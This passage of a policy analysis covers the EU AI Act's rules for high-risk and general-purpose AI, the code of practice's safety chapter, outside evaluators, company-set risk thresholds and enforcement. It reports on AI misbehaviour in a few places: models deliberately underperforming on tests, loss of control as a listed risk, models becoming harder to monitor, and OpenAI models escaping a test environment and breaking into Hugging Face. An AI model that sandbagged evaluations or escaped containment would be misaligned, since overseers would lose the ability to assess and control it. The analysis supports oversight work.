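The judgment helps less with standards still in development. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the standard, so neither drafts nor minutes are part of EU law. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the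 public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, credits the Commission with keeping the standards bodies accountable and reviewing the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. That request is the headline of the Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

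The decision clears the Commission of misconduct, but the critics still have a good point about transparency, because the public enquiry shows people only a finished draft. If a future standard accepted a ratio of 80% for hiring tools, a jobseekers' association could object to the figure, but without minutes it couldn't find out who had proposed it or whether the committee had considered 90%.

A Commission proposal to replace the EU's general law on standards could change this. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes openness in computing, welcomed the proposal. Parliament and the Council could use the new law to require standards bodies to publish their experts' affiliations. Companies could stay on the committee, but readers of a standard would at least know whose employees helped write it.

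## General-purpose AI models

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, so most of the leading providers rely on a code of practice. Under the code, each company decides how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning but doesn't approve a model before its release.

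### Why these models need separate rules

The AI Act's high-risk rules are based on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model doesn't have just one. The same model can translate a lease, write software and score a CV, and its maker can't test it for every use customers may find. The Act therefore defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

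Compliance with rules about an organisation's processes doesn't show what a general-purpose AI model can do, because training can give the model abilities that nobody planned. An audit could confirm that a company followed all its procedures for choosing data and approving releases, but it wouldn't measure whether the new model is much better than the last one at breaking into computer networks.

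General-purpose models are also components of other companies' products. If the maker of the applicant-ranking tool stops training its own model and builds on another company's large language model, it is still the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Articles 9 to 15. But it now knows little about the data behind its tool. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers. The tool's maker could be both a fine-tuner and an integrator, and would depend on the model provider for information.

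### What every model provider must do

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
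3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
4. Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

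The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider doesn't need an outside assessment or a certificate before release. If the ranking tool's maker finds that it doesn't receive enough information to explain the tool's errors, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

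Providers also need to know whether their model is general-purpose. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if it can generate language, images or video from text and its training took more than 10²³ *floating-point operations* (single steps of arithmetic). A model can meet this test without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it, because the legal definition depends on how general the model is.

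A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six operations per *parameter* (an adjustable number in the model) for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the Commission's figure.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the ranking tool's maker trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it would use about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. It would need 25,000 times as many to reach the one-third threshold. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

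### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act places further duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model falls below this threshold when trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, but training it on 30 trillion would take about 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, putting it above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

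The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so objecting does not delay them. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons.

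This is stricter than the exemption for listed high-risk systems because a model provider has to persuade the Commission, whereas no one has to approve a provider's use of that exemption. But the model provider still counts its own training compute, and outsiders can't easily check the figure.

The threshold may also now be too low. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these duties. In a July 2025 statement, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the figure. The consolidated text of July 2026 still uses 10²⁵. As the most advanced models improve, more providers above the threshold will be able to argue that their models are not among the most advanced, and the Commission will have to spend time reviewing those arguments.

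*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists the added duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The article doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or require an outside evaluator. The code of practice supplies most of the detail.

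### How the Safety and Security chapter works

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter makes ten commitments.

The company first writes a *framework*, a document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and who is responsible. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Every year, or sooner if something undermines the framework, the company assesses whether it is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

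Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- Loss of human control over the model
- Large-scale cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of people

The company must look for others too, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health, and decide which of them are systemic.

The company then tests the model. Testers must try to draw out its full abilities, with as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should have enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

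To judge the results, the company defines *risk tiers*, levels of capability that call for increasingly strong safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It chooses the tiers and the margin itself but must justify both.

Suppose a company sets the threshold for a higher risk tier at success in 50% of simulated attacks on business networks, and its new model succeeds in 41%. With a safety margin of 5 percentage points, the company treats the result as 46% and keeps its current safeguards. With a margin of 10 points, it treats the result as 51% and must add the higher tier's safeguards. The code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the company initially decides whether that is 5 or 10 points.

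The company may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. By the time of release, it must send the AI Office a *Model Report* that explains this decision and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The report must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim one without delay. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

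The AI Office therefore gets much more information than a market surveillance authority will routinely receive about a hiring tool. It can question the tiers, but the company can release the model without waiting for the Office's response.

### When outside evaluators must test a model

The code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. They take part in the full risk assessment, which the company carries out before the first release and repeats when it updates the Model Report. The company can reuse earlier work that is still valid. It can omit the outside evaluators in only two cases.

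The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The reference model must have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

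1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a new flagship model that is better at hacking than its predecessor could not, at least for the risk of cyberattacks.

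The second exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the added uncertainty from the missing tests when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company in the earlier example might widen its margin from 5 points to 10 and so have to add safeguards. The code doesn't specify how much extra caution is enough.

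In either case, the company has to justify the exception in its Model Report. It doesn't need permission.

Evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control, but the company selects them and explains its choice. This is a weaker check than a notified body's assessment, because the evaluators don't issue or refuse a certificate. They report their findings, and the company decides what those mean for the release. This check is still more than the AI Act requires for the ranking tool.

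After a model's release, the code also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer." The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections matter because outside evaluators have often had only limited access to the models they test.

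### Who has signed, and what signing is worth

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign.

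A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties. It must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright.

Articles 53 and 55 let providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only following such a standard gives them a presumption of conformity. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes signing the code as a way to create a presumption of compliance, which goes further than the law. Signing still has considerable practical benefits, since the Commission has accepted the code as adequate and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But if the AI Office thinks a company's cyber tier is too high, it doesn't first have to rebut a legal presumption in the company's favour.

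### The American approach

NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies the agency's framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, false statements made with confidence, harmful bias and leaks of private data. It suggests just over 200 actions, each linked to an outcome in the framework's Core.

The profile covers a wider range of risks than the code makes compulsory, and more of them are relevant to a company that builds on someone else's model. The ranking tool's maker could use the profile to check whether its new language model invents qualifications that aren't in a CV. The profile also suggests that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and use them in deciding whether to go ahead with a release. The organisation chooses the thresholds, as it does under the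 EU code, but under the profile it doesn't have to justify them to anyone.

The US government also tests some models itself. In August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its staff don't depend on fees from the laboratories, so in that respect they are more independent than a contractor hired by one. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center can't block a release based on its test results.

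When outside evaluators' access to a model is voluntary, the company can withhold it. Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that this makes safety depend on a company's goodwill. The EU code would only partly solve this problem, because it requires qualified outside evaluators but doesn't entitle any particular institute to be one of them.

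### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at AI laboratories

Several companies that develop or supply general-purpose models hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system. Microsoft obtained a certificate that year for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The first AWS certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, which customers use to access models from several developers.

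Customers can learn different things from these certificates because their scopes differ. Microsoft's certificate for an office assistant covers how the company manages that product and may not cover how the underlying model was trained. The Bedrock certificate covers Amazon's own processes, so it is not evidence of how another company trained a model that Amazon offers. Anthropic's certificate is closer to model development, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's hacking or biology capabilities.

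If the ranking tool's maker licenses a model from a certified laboratory, it can cite the certificate when it explains how it chose its supplier. It will still need to get the documentation that Article 53 entitles it to and run its own test for bias.

### The dispute over thresholds that companies set

The main criticism of the code is that companies judge themselves by standards they write. Martino Lena argues that signatories justify "conduct and criteria they set themselves" and that choices about values can pass as technical method. One of her examples is OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and when the model refused during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task.

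How refusals are counted can change a result a great deal. A model that completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40 has a success rate of 70% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures and 50% if they are left out. OpenAI uses the cautious method, which assumes that the model could have done what it refused to do. Martino Lena calls this defensible but worries that a less cautious company could choose another method, and that a reader comparing the two scores might not notice.

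*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also addresses comparison, and finds that companies' thresholds are often incomparable or impossible to audit. If one company defines its cyber tier as 50% of simulated attacks and another as "significant help to a skilled attacker", nobody can tell which is stricter. The paper proposes translating the companies' wording into minimum figures for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, and listing the evidence an auditor would need for each. Companies could still set stricter limits. Enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences.

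AI companies' written safety frameworks have scored poorly against criteria adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' documents using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not how safe their models are, and they depend on the weights the researchers chose. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

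Defenders of company-set thresholds can argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed limits. A limit of 50% on a test from 2025 means little once every new model scores 95%, and officials may take longer to agree on a new test than companies take to release a new model. Martino Lena herself thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes instead that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements and require each company to explain its decision at each point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of company frameworks uncertain and notes that they rarely contain explicit numerical risk thresholds, but considers them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use.

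The argument about speed is a good reason to keep figures out of the Act, where only lawmakers could change them, but it is much weaker against minimum figures that the AI Office could revise each year. A company competing to release first has an interest in a high tier and a small margin, and the people a cyberattack would harm have no say in either. Common minimums would leave companies free to be more careful while preventing the least careful one from pressuring the rest to lower their standards. Outside audits would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessments of leading companies' safety and security practices.

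### How well signatories have complied

The AI Office spent the first year mostly in discussion with providers. The European Commission reported in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published around the start of enforcement in August 2026, that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it. It called discussions with providers its first choice for assessing compliance. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of how its practices align with the code, but the account is the company's description of itself.

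The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing and updating their frameworks as the US and EU deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its index assesses company safety in general rather than compliance with the code.

Some of the commitments are still unclear. In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk. The code separates the managers who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who check that the controls work. The report found that this division of responsibilities was the part of its commitment that most needed clarification, and it added a detailed checklist, which companies did not have during the code's first year.

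Formal scrutiny began on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, how they changed their risk assessments afterwards, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. As of early December, it appears not to have published an assessment of any individual signatory.

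An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), objects that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify the training compute and test results that companies report. To check the company's 41% score, an official would need to rerun the simulated attacks with the same model and equally skilled testers. Five random samples in a Model Report can show that a test took place, but not whether a better attempt would have reached 50%.

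## Who can investigate and what follows

Officials need a legal right to see an AI system, its data and its records in order to check a company's own test results. The AI Act gives national authorities that right for most AI systems, and gives the AI Office similar rights over general-purpose models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has only the access its contract with the company allows, and NIST has no power to investigate anyone.

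### What a national authority can demand

Market surveillance authorities get many of their powers from the EU's general law on product checks. They can demand documents, inspect premises without warning and buy samples under a false identity. An official could therefore pose as a German employer, buy the applicant-ranking tool and feed it 1,000 invented CVs.

Article 74 of the AI Act also gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request. They must need it to assess conformity, and must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, considers this power probably excessive in most cases, because the code may be vast, change constantly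 and be too hard for most officials to understand. CMS seems right about the difficulty, but the two conditions already make source code a last resort. Testing a ranking tool with the invented CVs would probably reveal more about its bias than reading its code.

Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also see this material. CMS counts 208 of them. Since the Digital Omnibus, they have to request the material from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. They can still use any right they have under other laws to question the company directly.

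### Orders to correct, withdraw or recall

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The deadline is normally no more than 15 working days. That is long enough to change a setting but may be too short to retrain and retest a ranking model, so the company might have to withdraw the system first and repair it afterwards.

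If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the other countries must take appropriate measures too, so a ban in one country could spread across the EU. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction or ban was justified.

Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, an authority can require a company to take measures when a high-risk system meets all the requirements but still presents a risk. The ranking tool, for example, might follow every harmonised standard and still disadvantage applicants in a way that no standard covers.

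### How an authority can challenge a low-risk classification

Article 80 covers providers that use the exemption for listed systems. For example, an official might suspect that the searchable CV database discussed earlier selects candidates through its search function, although its maker registered it as a preparatory tool. The authority then evaluates the software against the exemption's four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the software is high-risk, it must order the maker to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline.

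The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the software to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under Article 80. This is fair to companies with borderline products, but it also means a provider risks little by choosing a convenient interpretation, because intent is hard to prove. It might save three years of compliance costs before an authority investigates.

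The authority can use the EU database to choose which systems to check. It would have to find unregistered products some other way and use its general powers. None of this applies to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027.

### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets maximum fines for three kinds of breach. For most companies, the maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, it is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, but only for the last two rows of this table.

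| Breach | Maximum in the Act | Large company, turnover €2 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1 million |

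Suppose the ranking tool's maker is the small mid-cap in the last column, with 400 staff. If it never examined its training data for bias, the maximum fine is 3% of €100 million, or €3 million. Before the amendment, the maximum would have been €15 million. If the company added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the maximum would be €35 million, because the concession for small mid-caps doesn't cover prohibited practices.

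These are maximums. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and how much the company cooperated.

### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its four main powers: requesting documents and information, evaluating a model, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

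The power to evaluate matters most for the company in the earlier example, which reported that its model succeeded in 41% of simulated cyberattacks. The AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, could get access to the model and rerun the test. Article 92 allows this to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the company's documents are insufficient. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Office can order the company to reduce that risk.

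The Office can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in September that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had publicly raised this possibility for "extreme cases" after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply by switching off access. If it had published the weights, users would keep the copies they had already downloaded, and a recall would achieve much less.

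### The AI Office and AI systems

Articles 75a to 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added, set out the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises. Those systems would include the ranking tool if its maker had also trained the underlying general-purpose model.

The Office can ask a company for information by *simple request* or by formal decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A request by formal decision is compulsory and can be enforced with daily penalties. The Office can also order access to the system, bring in outside experts and make the company preserve data.

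During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, using the police if needed. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether it is necessary. Officials have no right to enter premises outside the EU, so the Office would have to rely on documents and remote access to investigate a company with offices only in Texas.

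A company under investigation can offer *commitments*. The ranking tool's maker might promise to compare shortlisting rates for women and men every quarter and to suspend any version that falls below 80%. The AI Office can make the promise binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks the promise or gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. Commitments can produce a remedy faster than a long dispute, but the case may end without a finding that the company broke the law. The Office must still publish the decision, including the company's name.

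Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order changes, impose a fine and reclaim the cost of its work. It can also impose *periodic penalties*, which grow each day until the company complies, by up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. A group with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so it could owe up to €500,000 for each day it refused to hand over records. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any of these payments.

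National authorities can't take over such a case, but they can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and may decline if it gives reasons. The Commission has also drafted procedural rules, and the Future of Life Institute commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It is unclear whether the final rules are in force.

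### What authorities had done by December 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities and choose one as the *single point of contact* for the Commission and other countries. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contacts for only eight of the 27: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The last three countries' choices still awaited final national adoption.

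Germany has since caught up, with its federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, taking over market surveillance in July. In *Single Point of Contact*, the regulator describes its role as the country's central contact. Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Brinsa's *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of 7 September still showed several countries without an authority. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his firm's website, so this is not the best source, and it is unclear how many of those countries still lacked an authority in December.

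The roughly 2,000 authorities in the title of the CMS article appear to be mostly existing regulators of ordinary products, from lifts to toys, and include Greece's recycling agency. Many of them will be responsible for AI in the products they already check, but they may not employ anyone who can test a hiring tool. Article 70 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's website, requires member states to provide "adequate technical, financial and human resources" but sets no minimum number of staff.

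The AI Office is also small for its task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in its evaluation unit in July, and Uuk reported about 40 in its AI safety unit in October. These staff have to understand models from some of the world's richest companies, and the Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office only within the EU's normal budget procedure. Mätzler reports that the Office has added a lead scientific adviser for model testing and separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

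Its first formal requests to model providers, sent on 24 August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers, but did not name the companies. Uuk reported that in November, signatories of an open letter were still urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. As of early December, the Commission appears not to have fined a model provider or restricted a model. It is unclear whether any national authority has opened a formal case against an AI system.

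In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Uuk calls this a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Even a much larger AI Office would have had to determine whether the law allowed it to act.

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet and some countries still had no authority, so Regnier's statement in September that the Act was "fully enforced" was too generous. But four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office won't use its stronger powers.

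### Losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the heaviest penalty is the loss of the certificate. The company and its certifier agree in their contract to follow the rules on suspension and withdrawal. While a certificate is suspended, it is invalid and the company may not advertise it. The certifier restores it if the company fixes the problem in time, and otherwise withdraws it or narrows its scope.

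An outsider can start this process with a complaint. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers, requires them to have a complaints procedure. When a complaint concerns a certified company, the certifier must pass it on to the company and consider whether the management system is working. People not previously involved in the matter must make or approve the decision on the complaint. The certifier can also carry out an extra audit at short notice.

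Suppose a German employer complains to the certifier that the ranking tool's maker ignored three reports of biased rankings. The certifier could ask for the complaints log and find that nobody had investigated the reports. That would be a nonconformity, and the certifier could suspend the certificate if the failure was serious or persistent. But if the maker had investigated the reports and accepted the bias under its own criteria, the certifier would have much less to object to. The certifier can't order a recall, fine the maker or compensate an applicant.

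Certifiers must also act on misleading claims about a certificate. If the company advertised its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the tool was unbiased, the certifier could demand a correction and ultimately withdraw the certificate. The certifier may be reluctant to act because the company pays it. An employer that gets no satisfactory answer from the certifier can complain to the accreditor, which can suspend the certifier's accreditation.

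If the company's largest contract requires the certificate, losing it could still cost more than a fine.

### How other law gives the NIST framework force

Because the NIST framework itself carries no penalties, any consequences come from statutes, contracts and the law on deception.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring. A company could have defended itself if it had found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Colorado postponed the law and then, as Dhiman notes, repealed and replaced it in 2026.

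The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, still refers to NIST. The act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days after a formal notice to correct a violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company fails to correct, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that can't be corrected.

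The Texas act protects a company that both substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework and discovers the violation through its own internal review. This defence may rarely matter for hiring tools, because the act states that unequal results alone are not enough to show intent to discriminate, and most biased tools are probably the result of bad data rather than intent.

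The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress appears not to have passed a general override by early December 2026. The Texas defence therefore still stands, but a company would be unwise to base its whole compliance programme on it.

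Contracts can require more than either statute does. If a Texas employer's purchase contract requires the ranking tool's maker to test every release for bias and share the results, as the NIST framework suggests, the employer can demand the results and end the contract if they don't arrive. A promise to "align with NIST" is much harder to enforce because the framework has no pass mark.

A contract can make a voluntary document binding, as happened to MORSECORP, a US defence contractor. Its contracts required it to follow NIST's cybersecurity controls and report its own score, on a scale from −203 to 110. It reported 104 in 2021. An outside consultant told the company in 2022 that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until 2023, after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly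 make false claims for government money. The case concerned cybersecurity, not AI, but it shows that an inaccurate self-assessment can lead to legal claims when the buyer is the government.

The law on deception covers public claims as well. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against accessiBe for claiming that its AI tool could make any website comply with voluntary accessibility guidelines. The company agreed to pay $1 million. By the same logic, the ranking tool's maker could ignore the NIST framework without breaking the law, but could be liable if it falsely advertised that it compared results for women and men before every release. In Germany, competitors can sue over such misleading advertising. These rules work best against specific claims, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its claims vague.

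### One complaint in Munich and another in Houston

Suppose that in 2028 an engineer in Munich suspects the ranking tool rejected her because she is a woman. The company first sold the tool in Germany in January that year, so the high-risk duties apply. She complains to the Bundesnetzagentur, which decides to investigate.

The authority asks the employer for its logs and the company for its technical documentation. According to the documentation, the tool passed the 80% test, but only on applications for office jobs. Officials then submit 1,000 pairs of CVs for engineering jobs, identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. The tool shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women, so the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. The authority orders the company to correct or withdraw the tool within 15 working days, and can fine the company up to €3 million.

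The engineer doesn't get the job or any compensation through this procedure. She would have to seek those under discrimination law. If the company had sold its first copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, the authority couldn't have used Articles 9 to 15.

Another engineer, in Houston, has the same experience with the same tool. She writes to the Texas attorney general, who can demand information about the tool's purpose, data and known limits. The company's records show a ratio of 60% for engineering jobs but no intention to disadvantage women. That probably doesn't violate the Texas AI act, so the company doesn't need the defence based on NIST.

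Federal law is more useful to her, because it can prohibit hiring practices with unequal results even when the employer didn't intend to discriminate. But in 2025 the agency that enforces it, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, moved to close complaints based only on such results, so she might have to sue without its help. If the company had falsely advertised that it tested the tool on engineering jobs, the Texas attorney general could bring a separate case for deception, which might be a greater risk to the company than a state case over the rankings.

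### Can later enforcement make up for self-assessment?

The German MEP Axel Voss said this autumn that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a call for a new institution. The Munich case illustrates the underlying problem. Nobody tested the tool on engineering jobs until someone complained, and by then other women had lost interviews too.

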